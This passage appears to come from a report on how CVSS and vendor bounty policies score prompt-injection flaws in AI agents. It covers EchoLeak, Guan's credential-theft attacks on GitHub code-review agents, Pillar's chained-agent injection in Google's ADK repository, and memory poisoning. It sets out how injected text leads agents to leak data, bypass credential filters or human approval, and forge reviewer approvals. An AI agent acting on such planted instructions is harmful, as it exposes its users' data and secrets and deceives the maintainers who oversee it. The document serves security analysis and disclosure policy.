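The Vercel flaws required untrusted code inside the sandbox, such as a malicious dependency or build script. NVD's *CVE-2026-64650* describes this condition for the Codex package, and NVD's *CVE-2026-64651* lists the same condition and vector for the OpenCode package. Local is the right Attack Vector because the attacker works by running code on the machine. Both flaws also required Linux and an active session with tools from the host, but the vectors don't reflect these requirements. That is at least partly because, under FIRST's rule about configurations, the scorer has to assume a setup in which the attack works.

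An attacker had to be able to change or add to the session history, yet Google's vector sets both Privileges Required and Attack Requirements to None. OSV's *CVE-2026-4810* (2026) lists identical base metrics and the same score of 9.3 for an earlier flaw in the same kit that let an unauthenticated attacker run code. Google's choice is defensible if some applications accept session history from anonymous callers. If only logged-in users can supply it, Privileges Required should be Low. If the attack depends on how a developer stores sessions, Attack Requirements could reasonably be Present.

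#### Where the scorers put the harm

The attacker's starting position doesn't explain all of the gap. FIRST's guide includes a local flaw that requires an ordinary account and still scores 8.5. Vercel's flaws required no account on the machine, according to their vectors, but scored 2.2 points lower, mainly because GitHub, which scored them, assigned the High ratings to subsequent systems and gave the package itself only a Low rating for integrity. CVSS 4.0 adds much less to the score for serious harm to other systems than for the same harm to the system with the flaw.

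GitHub's reasoning is easy to follow, since an attacker could use the host's tools to look up secrets, deploy software or call cloud services, all of which affect systems outside the package. But the AgentCore flaw also did its damage through tools. AWS says that the impact "was limited to the tools configured on a given harness", meaning the tools the customer had attached to the agent. Such tools often act on other systems, yet the vector that INCIBE reproduces counts all the harm as inside AgentCore. The 8.6 and the 6.3 therefore differ partly because the two vectors classify the same kind of harm differently.

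The AgentCore score also depends on whether one trusts a model to enforce security rules. FIRST counts only what an attacker gains from a flaw. A logged-in user could presumably already ask the agent to use its tools, so the user gained only the tool calls that the model or its controls would have refused. High ratings make sense if those refusals are a real security boundary. Someone who doesn't trust a model to enforce security rules would say that the user gained less, and that the tools should have checked the user's permissions themselves.

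### What no base metric records

The CVSS base metrics don't cover some properties that matter a great deal in an agent. FIRST lets other organisations add metrics to CVSS in separate groups, as long as they don't change the existing metrics. OWASP's AIVSS raises a CVSS score according to an agent's capabilities.

The CVSS metrics don't record how autonomous an agent is. User Interaction shows whether a person has to help the attack succeed, but not what the agent can do afterwards before anyone checks on it. An agent that makes one tool call per question can have the same vector as one that works alone all night. The optional Automatable metric covers only whether the attacker can automate attacks on many targets.

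The CVSS metrics also do not record how long a change lasts. AWS (2026) reported that the memory tools in Strands could let a logged-in user read, change or delete other users' memories. A false memory might mislead another person's agent for months, but a scorer could give it the same Integrity rating as a change that disappears at the end of the session, because Integrity measures how much an attacker can alter and how serious the direct consequences are. The Zenity researchers could also alter long-term memory, which would have let an attacker keep control of an agent after the first intrusion.

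CVSS also has no metric for whether the harm can be undone. The optional Recovery metric, with the values Automatic, User and Irrecoverable, describes how a service returns to normal operation. Suppose an attacker makes an agent pay a false invoice and email a customer list to a stranger. No one can recall the list, and the money may be gone, but the agent is still running normally, so there is no service to restore.

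## When does a prompt injection count as a vulnerability?

A finding gets a CVE and an official CVSS score only if someone with the authority to assign them accepts it as a vulnerability. A missing password check clearly qualifies, but a vendor may respond to a prompt injection report by saying that the model behaved as language models normally do. Many vendors are the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) for their own products, so their answer is often final.

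An agent might read an email from a supplier, follow an instruction hidden in it and send the supplier a customer list. The owner had given the agent permission to read and send mail, and there may be no faulty line of code. People disagree about whether this is a vulnerability, and about whose it is.

### The main positions

One view is that prompt injection is a known property of language models, so it is not a defect of any particular product. A technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by CyberScoop, writes that current models "do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data". A programmer can prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the data to the database separately, but a model receives instructions and data as one text. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, still called injection an "unresolved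 problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

*There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) argues that a vendor who blocks one prompt and calls the flaw fixed gives users a false sense of security, because another prompt will work, often the same day. It treats injection as a design trade-off between what an agent can do and how much risk it carries. That is a good argument against calling the flaw fixed, but it doesn't justify vendors keeping quiet about it. The essay also says defenders deserve to know how much risk their agent carries, and no one is responsible for telling them if injection isn't treated as anyone's defect.

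Others look only at the outcome. In their view, which Piao, Li and Woods (2025) describe in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it passes through a database query or a language model. The email attack counts because a stranger got the customer list. This view is close to the CVE Program's definition, which also depends on harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability.

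Deciding which boundary the attacker crossed is hard because vendors treat a user's consent as moving it. For example, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has a mode that accepts all edits automatically, and other software on the machine may then run the edited files. Under its bug bounty rules of May 2026, Anthropic holds the user who turned the mode on responsible and doesn't consider this a vulnerability.

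On a third view, the framework is at fault for acting on untrusted text. In the email example, it let the agent send out a file without anyone's approval just after reading a stranger's message. Maintainers can act on this view by removing a tool, requiring approval or keeping credentials out of the agent's reach. But framework developers often don't choose the agent's tools, and an agent that could never act on outside text couldn't answer email.

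There is little disagreement when an injection gets past a specific safeguard in a product. The two Strands flaws received CVEs because a crafted prompt could bypass human approval, and a check that can be bypassed is an ordinary flaw whatever one thinks about models.

### What vendors accept

Piao and colleagues read the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of these companies, 36% had no public channel for reporting a flaw, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws. Among the policies that mentioned prompt injection, ten accepted it and four excluded it. For jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules, three accepted them and eight did not.

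Eight of the companies excluded AI findings because they wanted a demonstrated security impact, and seven because they considered the behaviour expected. Five objected that testers couldn't reproduce the result consistently, and two said they couldn't patch the problem. The numbers are small and the policies date from 2025 or earlier, but they show that a vendor may reject a finding for reasons unrelated to how much harm it does.

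Whether a prompt injection qualifies for a bounty can depend on how reliably it works. OpenAI (2026) opened a separate bounty programme in March for safety and abuse problems, including those that don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. It accepts attacks in which a third party's text hijacks a user's agent, but only if they work at least half the time. An attack that succeeds one time in five wouldn't qualify, though its unreliability might hardly lower its CVSS 4.0 score.

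### Microsoft's classification

Microsoft publishes one of the most detailed sets of rules, a table that its security staff use to sort reports about AI systems. It rates a prompt injection by what the attacker gains and whether the victim has to do anything. These are the entries that matter most for agents:

| What the attacker achieves | Microsoft's rating |
|---|---|
| Takes another user's data or performs privileged actions as that user, with no click by anyone | Critical |
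| Does the same, but a user has to click at least once | Important |
| Extracts confidential text that another user gave the model | Important |
| Extracts another user's text that is general or public | Low |
| Extracts the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model | Not a vulnerability |
| Gets the model to produce harmful content | In or out of scope, with no severity rating |

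"Important" is the second-highest of Microsoft's four severity levels, above Moderate and Low. The distinction between no click and one click resembles CVSS's User Interaction metric.

Microsoft describes the ratings as guidelines and also considers how easy an attack is. SearchLeak, a chain of three flaws in its Copilot assistant that allowed data theft, shows how much discretion this gives the company. Microsoft gave the chain a CVE and rated it Critical, according to CPO Magazine's *"SearchLeak" Copilot Vulnerability Chain*. But the victim had to follow a link, as United Nations University notes, and on a plain reading of the table, a flaw that requires a click is Important.

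The rules have also changed. When Microsoft introduced the classification in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, it listed system-prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability, with a severity that depended on how confidential the prompt was. It also argued that getting text into a prompt is not in itself a vulnerability, and that an altered answer only the attacker sees is out of scope. Microsoft has since dropped prompt extraction from the list but kept these exclusions. Google, in its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, accepted prompt extraction only if the prompt contained sensitive information. A researcher could therefore report the same leak to both companies and have only one accept it.

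HackingPassion, a security blog, writes that the security researcher John Russell reported four problems in Copilot, including a leaked system prompt and a way to run commands inside its sandbox, and that Microsoft closed the cases as not qualifying. The decision on the system prompt follows directly from the table, and the one on the sandbox is reasonable if the sandbox held nothing that belonged to anyone else.

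### Security findings and unsafe output

CVSS scores the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, which harmful content alone doesn't cause. Microsoft leaves such content unrated for the same reason. *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026), an article for the bug bounty platform Intigriti, distinguishes two kinds of finding. If an injected instruction makes a shop's chatbot look up another customer's order, the flaw breaches confidentiality, so CVSS can score it. If a user gets the chatbot to produce hateful language, the harm may be serious, but nobody has read protected data, altered anything or disrupted the service.

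The CVSS base score would therefore be 0, no matter how offensive the output is. The safety metrics in CVSS 4.0 don't apply either, because they cover only physical injury from exploiting a technical flaw.

Barlow proposes rating unsafe output by the type of harm, who sees it and the worst outcome for the company. Hateful text in the marketing of a children's book would rank far above the same text on an internal page. Intigriti sells severity tables of this kind, which it draws up with each customer. These tables may suit the customer well, but ratings would not be comparable between companies.

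Some findings are hard to classify. In August 2026, Microsoft published a CVE for a prompt-injection flaw in its Edge browser for iPhones and scored it 5.4 (Medium) under CVSS 3.1. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* reproduces the record, which describes the effect as spoofing. Spoofing generally means passing off something false as genuine. Misleading output can therefore get a score when an outsider causes it and someone else is the victim.

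If an agent misreads its owner's request and deletes the wrong folder, the owner loses data, which CVSS would normally count as harm to integrity and availability. But unlike a prompt injection, this accident has no attacker whose position and effort the other metrics could describe. Barlow classifies unsafe tool use as a safety finding, which seems right for accidents like this one but wrong when a stranger's text caused the action.

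### Bounties without CVEs

Aonan Guan's attacks on three agents that work inside GitHub clearly count as security findings by this test, because they exposed passwords and keys. Two of the agents started automatically when an outsider submitted text. The third, GitHub's Copilot Agent, started only after someone assigned it the attacker's request. The three companies' replies to Guan were quite different. By April 2026 all three had confirmed and paid for the findings, but none had issued a CVE or a public advisory.

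According to Guan's account, reproduced in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), Anthropic rated the flaw in Claude Code Security Review at 9.3 and later raised the score to 9.4, both Critical. Anthropic also told Guan that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It blocked one system command, added security advice to the documentation and paid $100. Its later rules, from May 2026, set the same payment for reports that lead to a change in documentation and class most flaws in its GitHub tools as outside its core products. A flaw can therefore receive a very high score and a low payment, because the two measure different things.

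Google paid $1,337 for the flaw in Gemini CLI Action. In SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan says Google responded by adding warnings to the agent's standing instructions but let the agent keep all its tools. Guan also considers Anthropic's fix too narrow, because blocking one command leaves others that could do the same job. A list of permitted tools would give the agent only what a code review needs.

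GitHub first closed the report as a known issue without significant risk and said it couldn't reproduce the attack. Guan then showed that Copilot's own code contained filters meant to keep credentials away from the agent's commands. GitHub reopened the report, paid $500 and called the problem a "previously identified architectural limitation" that it was working to restrict further. Because Guan had bypassed a safeguard that GitHub built to protect credentials, it is hard to dismiss the finding as a general property of models. Microsoft owns GitHub, and under Microsoft's table, credential theft after a single action by the victim would seem to be Important.

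Guan's view is close to the third position. Code-review agents have to read what outsiders write, so Guan doesn't consider the injected text a bug. In this view, the mistake is giving such an agent powerful tools and secrets in the same place.

The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* points out that without a CVE, vulnerability scanners can't warn people who still run an old version. The article suggests that the companies kept quiet because the usual process is designed for bugs that can be patched, while the remedies for injection are partial. But companies do publish advisories with partial remedies. The notice on CrewAI's flaws, for example, came out when no complete patch existed.

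### Google and the ADK repository

In June 2026 the security company Pillar reported a flaw in the GitHub repository where Google develops ADK, its agent framework. The flaw was in the project's automation, not in the software that developers install. Lisichkin (2026) explains in *I'll Just Call You* that one agent sorted code contributions from the public, while a more privileged agent took instructions only from trusted project members. The first agent posted its comments through a trusted member's account, so a contributor could plant text that led it to write a comment addressed to the privileged agent, which then followed the instructions.

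An attacker could use that agent to obtain a temporary access token, edit other people's comments, and make it look as though reviewers had approved a harmful contribution. A maintainer still had to add the contribution to the code, presumably after seeing the forged approval.

Google accepted the report, filed an internal bug and made the repository harder to attack. But its reward panel ruled in July that the finding didn't qualify for payment, saying that it doesn't reward reports that "require social engineering to enable a supply chain security compromise". Google gave Pillar an honourable mention instead.

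Human review does exist to stop bad contributions, and Lisichkin agrees that Google's safeguards kept the attack from compromising ADK. But the attack worked by falsifying the evidence the reviewer relies on. The attacker also needed no maintainer's help to take the token or edit comments, so a CVSS scorer could rate that loss of integrity without counting the possible compromise of the code.

Pillar's second report concerned a newer agent in the same repository. Anyone who opened an issue could run commands on the machine where that agent ran, and the machine held a long-lived access token and a key to a Google cloud project. Google judged the impact smaller than it looked because code went through an internal review before reaching the product. Google fixed the flaw by July 21 but had not decided on a reward when Lisichkin published the account on August 3.

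Nobody outside Google had anything to update in either case, so the lack of a CVE did less harm than in Guan's case. But the findings don't appear in any list of CVEs in agent software.

### CWE-1427

MITRE's CWE catalogue lists prompt injection as CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", and places it among the weaknesses specific to AI technology. The entry applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish a user's input from the developer's instructions. Because this definition locates the fault in how the product builds its prompts, it tends to make the framework responsible, although no known way of writing a prompt reliably separates input from instructions.

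CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 32 CVE records under CWE-1427 in late November 2026, the newest from November 25. GCVE's list had 19 in mid-October, and *CWE 1427*, an index from May, had seven. OpenClaw alone received 470 advisories in eleven weeks.

The label is an unreliable guide to how many injection flaws have a CVE. One of GCVE's 19 records concerns an MCP server for calculations that ran mathematical expressions as program code without checking them. Its score is 9.8, and the description would fit an ordinary code injection in any web service. Another index, vuln.today's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, lists 17 records, none of them Critical. One is for an industrial installer that loads files from the wrong folder, a flaw that appears unrelated to language models.

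Errors in the other direction are probably more common. CVE Find's *Détail du CWE-1427* reproduces MITRE's advice that a different entry may fit when a product builds prompts from third-party sources it shouldn't have trusted. Many attacks on agents fit that description. A CNA may also record only the final step, such as command injection, as happened with spacy-llm.

One flaw may get a CVE while a similar one does not. In three coding tools, the agent could take instructions from the name of a file in a project. Windsurf and Eclipse Theia each have a CVE for this under CWE-1427, but GitHub's Copilot Chat doesn't appear to have one. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* records the vendor's reply that this isn't a security issue because Workspace Trust, a feature that asks users whether they trust a project, should prevent the attack. The Theia flaw may differ in this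 respect, because the attack worked in projects the user had not marked as trusted. But a user who trusts a project's code has not necessarily agreed to let the agent follow instructions in its file names.

### The effect on counts of published flaws

A count of CVEs in agent software therefore leaves out much of what researchers have found, and it leaves out more for some vendors than for others. GitLab, a software development platform, found an injection flaw in its own product and published it in October 2026 with a score of 7.3, which is rated High. The flaw that Anthropic itself rated 9.4 is not in the count, so ranking the two companies by published flaws would penalise GitLab for publishing.

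When a vendor doesn't assign a CVE, an outside organization sometimes does. Context7, an MCP server that supplies coding agents with documentation, had a flaw that let an attacker plant instructions in what it delivered. Noma Security published the flaw in March 2026, and the vendor announced it in a LinkedIn post. VulnCheck, a security company that is also a CNA, assigned the CVE in August. Counts of CVEs therefore omitted the flaw for five months after it became public.

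The number of vulnerabilities also depends on how people group them. Under Anthropic's bounty rules, several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause earn one reward. Someone who sees injection as a single property of all language models could count hundreds of successful attacks as one vulnerability, while someone who blames each framework would count every unsafe combination of tools and credentials separately.

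The rise from seven CWE-1427 records in May to 32 in November is similarly ambiguous. Attacks may have become more common, but CNAs may also have begun accepting such reports more readily or using the label more often. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher would have to collect reports from blogs, bounty programmes and advisories, apply one definition to all of them, and record which ones the vendor had accepted.

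## Who assigns the score, and do scorers agree?

Anyone can calculate a CVSS score, so one flaw may have several. The person who finds the flaw often proposes a score in their report, and the maintainers can change it when they draft the advisory. The CNA may then include a score in the CVE record. The CVE Program also lets CISA add information to other organisations' records, sometimes including a score. The NVD republishes the record, and its analysts may add their own score.

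These scorers know different things and have different reasons to rate a flaw high or low:

| Scorer | What the scorer knows | What may influence the score |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | The attack, but often not how customers use the product | Bounties usually rise with severity |
| Maintainer or vendor | The code and its intended uses | A high score can embarrass the project, but it also persuades users to update |
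| Outside CNA, such as GitHub | The report and the maintainers' draft | It has little stake in any one product, but many requests to process |
| NVD | Only public information | Its analysts assume the worst where details are missing |
| CISA | Public information and evidence of attacks | It wants government agencies to fix what attackers are using |

Large vendors such as Microsoft are CNAs for the software they maintain. NVD analysts rate a flaw 10.0 if the vendor publishes no details about it, which gives vendors some reason to explain their flaws.

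### Two scores for EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work email and documents. An attacker could email a user hidden instructions. If Copilot later read that email while answering the user's question, it could follow the instructions and leak data to the attacker.

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 (Critical) and the NVD scored it 7.5 (High), both under CVSS 3.1. GCVE (2025) lists both vectors. Both scorers judged that the attack works over a network, is easy, and needs no account or user action, which gives an exploitability subscore of 3.887. Both also chose High harm to confidentiality and none to availability. The scores differ because Microsoft chose Scope Changed and Low harm to integrity, while the NVD chose Scope Unchanged and no harm to integrity.

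Microsoft's score works out like this:

1. ISS = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0) = 0.6568
2. Impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)^15 = 4.717
3. Base score = Roundup(1.08 × (4.717 + 3.887)) = Roundup(9.29) = 9.3

The NVD's is simpler:

1. ISS = 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) = 0.56
2. Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595
3. Base score = Roundup(3.595 + 3.887) = Roundup(7.48) = 7.5

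Changing one metric at a time shows that Scope matters more than Integrity here:

| | No harm to integrity | Low harm to integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Scope Unchanged | 7.5 (NVD) | 8.2 |
| Scope Changed | 8.6 | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

The public description is one sentence and mentions only information disclosure, so the NVD's score fits what its analysts could see. Microsoft knew more about the attack, and may have chosen Scope Changed because Copilot reaches mail and files that other systems protect, and Low integrity impact because the attacker could steer Copilot's behaviour. The record gives no reason for either choice.

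Both scorers may also be wrong that the attack required no user interaction, because the user had to ask Copilot a question before it could work. If that counted as interaction, Microsoft's score would be 8.2 and the NVD's 6.5.

Readers may see only one of the two scores. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists 9.3, and Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists 7.5. Microsoft's full vector also includes temporal values for an official fix and no known exploit code, which would lower its score to 8.1.

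CISA added no CVSS score, but it assessed how much control an attacker would gain. According to the change history in Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), CISA recorded "partial" on June 11, 2025, and had changed this to "total" by June 14.

The disagreement had little practical effect because Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers, so customers had no patch to install. For a framework that people install themselves, the same gap could determine whether a team updates this week or next month.

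### How often official scores differ

Scoring disagreements like the one over EchoLeak are not unusual. Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026), in *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, compared CVSS 3.1 scores for about 44,000 CVEs that both a CNA and the NVD had scored by January 2025. The two scores differed for about 61% of them. This may overstate the disagreement, because NVD analysts told the researchers that people may take a missing NVD score to mean the NVD agrees with the CNA. If every CVE with only a CNA score counts as agreement, the share falls to 37%.

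The evidence is mixed on whether vendors understate the severity of flaws in their own products. Zhang and colleagues conclude that vendors score about 1.2 points higher than the NVD when the two disagree, and that security researchers acting as CNAs score about 1.1 points lower. However, these figures come from a regression that compares each type of CNA with the other types. Adding the regression's constant of −1.48 points puts a typical vendor slightly below the NVD. The regression explains only about 12% of the variation in the gaps between CNA and NVD scores.

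Bug bounty platforms that act as CNAs were especially likely to disagree with the NVD about harm. Their odds of disagreement were 2.2 times as high for integrity and 5.3 times as high for availability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that finders may stress certain kinds of harm to qualify for a reward. That is plausible, but the data cover only four platforms, and their overall scores, relative to the NVD's, were not significantly higher than those of other CNAs.

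The researchers also discussed examples with the NVD, six CNAs and seven other experts, and identified eight causes of disagreement. Some are simple mistakes in the data that a CNA submits. Others are descriptions with too little detail, information that only the CNA has, scoring decisions that the CNA doesn't explain, and different labels for the weakness or product. A single CVE may also cover two attack routes, and some of the CVSS rules are ambiguous. Finally, both scores may be right. For example, a Linux distribution may turn on a protection by default that the original software lacks, which makes the same flaw less severe there.

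A flaw in runC, a program that starts software containers, shows how these causes combine. The published vectors for the flaw, CVE-2019-5736, give scores of 7.5 from SUSE, 7.7 from Red Hat, and 8.6 from both Canonical and the NVD. Zhang and colleagues asked two analysts who had carried out the attack to score it. Their vector also gives 7.7, although they and Red Hat disagreed about what the attack requires. Red Hat rated the attack as complex and assumed the attacker needed no privileges, while the analysts found it simple, but only for someone who already had administrator rights inside the container.

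Scorers are not always consistent with themselves either. Zhang and colleagues found 159 groups of Microsoft CVEs with the same description, weakness type and product. Microsoft gave different vectors within 75 of these groups, and the NVD did so within 62. Some of these flaws may have differed in ways the shared descriptions left out.

### The NVD's 2026 change and AI tooling

Far fewer CVEs will now get a second score. NIST said on April 15, 2026, that the NVD had enriched nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Submissions in the first three months of 2026 were nearly a third higher than a year before. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," NIST's Harold Booth told a conference that day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). By November, the number of CVEs published during the year had passed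 100,000 (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026).

NIST still lists every CVE but labels those that meet none of its three priority criteria "Lowest Priority", as Security Magazine explains. It also moved backlogged CVEs from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. If someone revises a record after the NVD has enriched it, NIST analyses it again only when it knows of a change that materially affects the NVD's data.

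None of NIST's criteria for enriching a CVE mentions AI. A widely used framework such as LangChain may qualify if the federal government uses it, but a small project such as PraisonAI probably won't unless attackers exploit a flaw in it and CISA adds that flaw to the KEV catalogue. A second score would then come too late to give early warning. NIST accepts that its criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and anyone can email it to request enrichment of a CVE.

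For most small AI projects, therefore, no one at the NVD will routinely check the CNA's score. If the CNA gives no score, the record may have none unless CISA adds one. The CERT Coordination Center's notice on CrewAI, for example, had no CVSS scores. Some scanners also rely on the NVD's lists of affected products to match CVEs to installed software, so they may miss a flaw in an AI tool if the NVD hasn't added that list.

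The change will also hide disagreements between scorers. If Microsoft published EchoLeak today, the NVD would probably not add its own score of 7.5, and readers would see only Microsoft's 9.3.

The same problem makes it hard to tell whether scoring has improved. Before 2025, 48% of CNAs typically differed from the NVD on at least one metric. Zhang and colleagues found that this fell to 16% for CVEs published between February 2025 and March 2026. They suggest better descriptions may be the reason, since the share with ten words or fewer fell from over 20% to 2.4%. But the 48% and 16% figures both count a missing NVD score as agreement, and the NVD had a large backlog during this period, so some of the drop may be due to the NVD scoring fewer CVEs.

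### Do people agree when they read the same description?

Official scorers often have different information. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people agree when they have the same information. The study surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work and randomly assigned each to one of two groups. Everyone in a group scored the same four short vulnerability descriptions under CVSS 3.1.

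Participants agreed least on Scope. For each of the five flaws where the researchers examined it, about 60% of participants chose Unchanged and 40% chose Changed. Agreement ranged from 0.04 to 0.08 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." The dispute over EchoLeak's Scope is therefore unsurprising.

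Participants also disagreed about the Attack Vector for flaws that involve a malicious document. For a flaw in Adobe Acrobat, about 60% chose Local and 40% Network. For a flaw in how Google Chrome handles an image inside a PDF, 30% chose Local and 70% Network. FIRST's examples list Local for Acrobat and Network for Chrome. Scorers face the same choice with a coding agent that reads files and web pages.

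Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had rated before. Wunder and colleagues found that 68% of these participants changed at least one severity rating, and that 51 of the 118 repeated ratings (43%) changed. The descriptions were the same, so the participants had changed their minds or forgotten their earlier reasoning.

Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to how well participants scored. Participants who normally consult the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% had never read them. One participant admitted choosing a Physical attack vector just to get the score into the Low band.

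This study probably makes scoring look less consistent than it is in practice. The researchers chose metrics that experts had called problematic, and participants had only a short description of each flaw. At work, colleagues often review each other's scores. Even so, the flaws were common types that most participants said they often rated.

This study and the one by Zhang and colleagues both used CVSS 3.1, so they can't show whether scorers agree more under CVSS 4.0, which dropped the Scope metric.

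### Scoring by language models

Language models could score flaws much faster than people. NIST is developing automated systems for the NVD. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that NIST asked in August for ideas on adapting the database to AI-powered vulnerability research.

In *From Description to Score* (2026), Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues gave six models the descriptions of more than 31,000 CVEs and asked for the eight CVSS 3.1 base metrics. They left out the CVE numbers because, in a trial, the models used them to recall the published vectors. GPT-5 did best, matching 79% of the published metric values. Always choosing the most common value for each metric would match 57%. For Attack Complexity, GPT-5 beat that simple method by less than one percentage point.

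Even with 79% of the individual values right, GPT-5 may still get most vectors wrong. If its errors were independent, it would get all eight metrics right for only about 15% of CVEs. The true share is probably higher, because errors tend to occur together on difficult CVEs.

The models also made many of the same mistakes. All six chose the wrong value for Availability in 28.7% of cases, and combining their answers raised average accuracy by only one percentage point. Jafarikhah and colleagues blame vague descriptions. Another possible reason is that some of the published values are debatable.

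A model may also learn one scorer's habits instead of a general standard. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt an earlier scoring model and tested it on records from different CNAs. Its accuracy on User Interaction fell by about 40% for Wordfence, a CNA that often disagreed with the NVD about that metric.

#### Full bug bounty reports

Triage staff usually work from a finder's full report, which is much longer than a CVE description and may be written to persuade them. Feng, Li and Zhang (*Narratives Mislead*, October 2026) tested models on 240 such reports from Huntr, a bug bounty platform for AI software. The vendor and the finder had agreed on a CVSS vector for each report. The reports date from March 2024 or earlier, and 69 of them concern cross-site scripting, a common flaw in ordinary websites, so the results are not specific to agents.

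The eight main models are old. They include GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and several small open models, and the newest, DeepSeek-R1, came out in January 2025. The researchers tried up to four prompts with each model, varying whether the prompt included a worked example and step-by-step instructions.

The best combinations gave the right severity level for 49.58% of reports. Always answering Medium would have been right for 39.17%, and an older method based on word counts reached 42.92%. With 240 reports, each result has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Further training raised one small model to 56.25%, but the researchers chose the training settings using the same 240 reports, so this figure is probably too high.

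Every prompting setup overestimated the score of at least 45% of reports, and the worst overestimated 91%. One setup also underestimated 47.9% of reports, so its errors in the two directions must have been nearly balanced. Low-severity flaws were the hardest to recognise. When the prompt included an example, no model correctly identified more than one of the 25 Low reports. The smallest average error in any setup was 1.58 points from the agreed score.

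A few errors were arithmetic mistakes. Two models chose a vector that scores 10.0 but gave its score as 9.8. A developer can prevent this by having the model choose the metric values and letting an ordinary program calculate the score.

Feng and colleagues trace the other errors to three confusions:

- Possible harm and demonstrated harm. One report described a flaw that let an attacker overwrite files, and mentioned that this could lead to a wider takeover. The agreed vector had no harm to confidentiality, but every model that gave a usable answer rated it High.
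- The size of the harm and its Scope. In an example from the CVSS specification, a flaw in Microsoft Word lets an attacker compromise all of a computer's system files. The correct answer is Scope Unchanged, because Word and those files are under the same security authority. All eight models answered Changed, apparently because the harm was so serious.
- Missing information and the worst case. When a report left out details, the models often noted the gap and then assumed the worst.

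The first two confusions are clear mistakes under the CVSS rules, but the third is debatable. The NVD's analysts also assume the worst when a vendor withholds details, and FIRST tells scorers to assume a reasonable worst case for software libraries. The models may have learned to assume the worst from published scores. The researchers found the three confusions by studying four reports closely, so they don't know how many of the errors each one explains.

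#### Newer models and disputed answers

Feng and colleagues then tried two newer models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, on four reports. Each model scored the original version of each report and a version rewritten as a form, which separated what the finder had demonstrated from what the finder said could happen. Opus also had the CVSS specification and a Python interpreter, and it made no arithmetic errors.

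One report concerned a website that let users change their email address without entering their password. Opus scored the flaw 6.1 from the original report, reasoning that an attacker could change the address, reset the password and take over the account, although the finder had not claimed this. It scored the flaw 4.2 from the rewritten report, and 2.4 from an earlier version of the form that included an explicit statement that the finder had not claimed a takeover. The wording of a report can therefore still have a large effect on a newer model's score.

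It is also unclear what the right answer was. The published scores from Huntr and the NVD disagreed on three of the four reports:

| Flaw | Huntr | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| Running operating system commands | 9.3 (Critical) | 8.8 (High) |
| Running injected code | 9.4 (Critical) | 9.8 (Critical) |
| Changing an email address without a password | 8.1 (High) | 3.5 (Low) |

For the last flaw, Huntr's score included the account takeover and the NVD's did not. Opus's original 6.1 was 2.0 points below Huntr's score and 2.6 above the NVD's. Four reports are far too few to measure how well current models score. But they show that a model can't match "the correct score" much more closely than the people who set it agree with each other, and part of the older models' 50% error rate may come from disputed scores.

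### How large does a difference have to be?

A single disputed metric can change a CVSS 3.1 score by about a point. For EchoLeak, changing Scope alone raises the NVD's score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the published scores for runC span 1.1 points. Two disputed metrics account for the full 1.8-point gap between EchoLeak's scores.

A difference of less than one point is therefore too small to rank one flaw above another, even if the scores fall in different bands. For example, of the two LangGraph flaws that Porat combined, the SQL injection scored 7.3 (High) and the loader flaw scored 6.8 (Medium), but another competent scorer could reverse their order.

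A gap of one to two points is weak evidence of a real difference between the flaws, and comparing the vectors can show whether it comes from an often-disputed metric such as Scope. A gap of more than two points usually means that the scorers made very different judgements about what an attacker needs or can do. The flaws may really differ, or the scorers may have made different assumptions, as with the 4.6-point gap for the email flaw and the 2.5-point gap between the two PraisonAI flaws.

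These thresholds are rough, and they apply only to scores from the same version of CVSS. None of the studies measured how much scorers disagree about agent frameworks. They could well disagree more about these than about other software, since Scope and harm are hard to judge without knowing which tools and credentials an agent has.

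## Do scoring systems made for AI do better?

CVSS doesn't record how autonomous an agent is, how long a change lasts or whether anyone can undo the harm. Several groups have built scoring systems for AI to fill these gaps, and others have adapted older methods. To improve on CVSS, such a system should separate serious flaws from minor ones better, and someone should have tested whether its results are right.

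### How poorly does CVSS separate attacks on AI?

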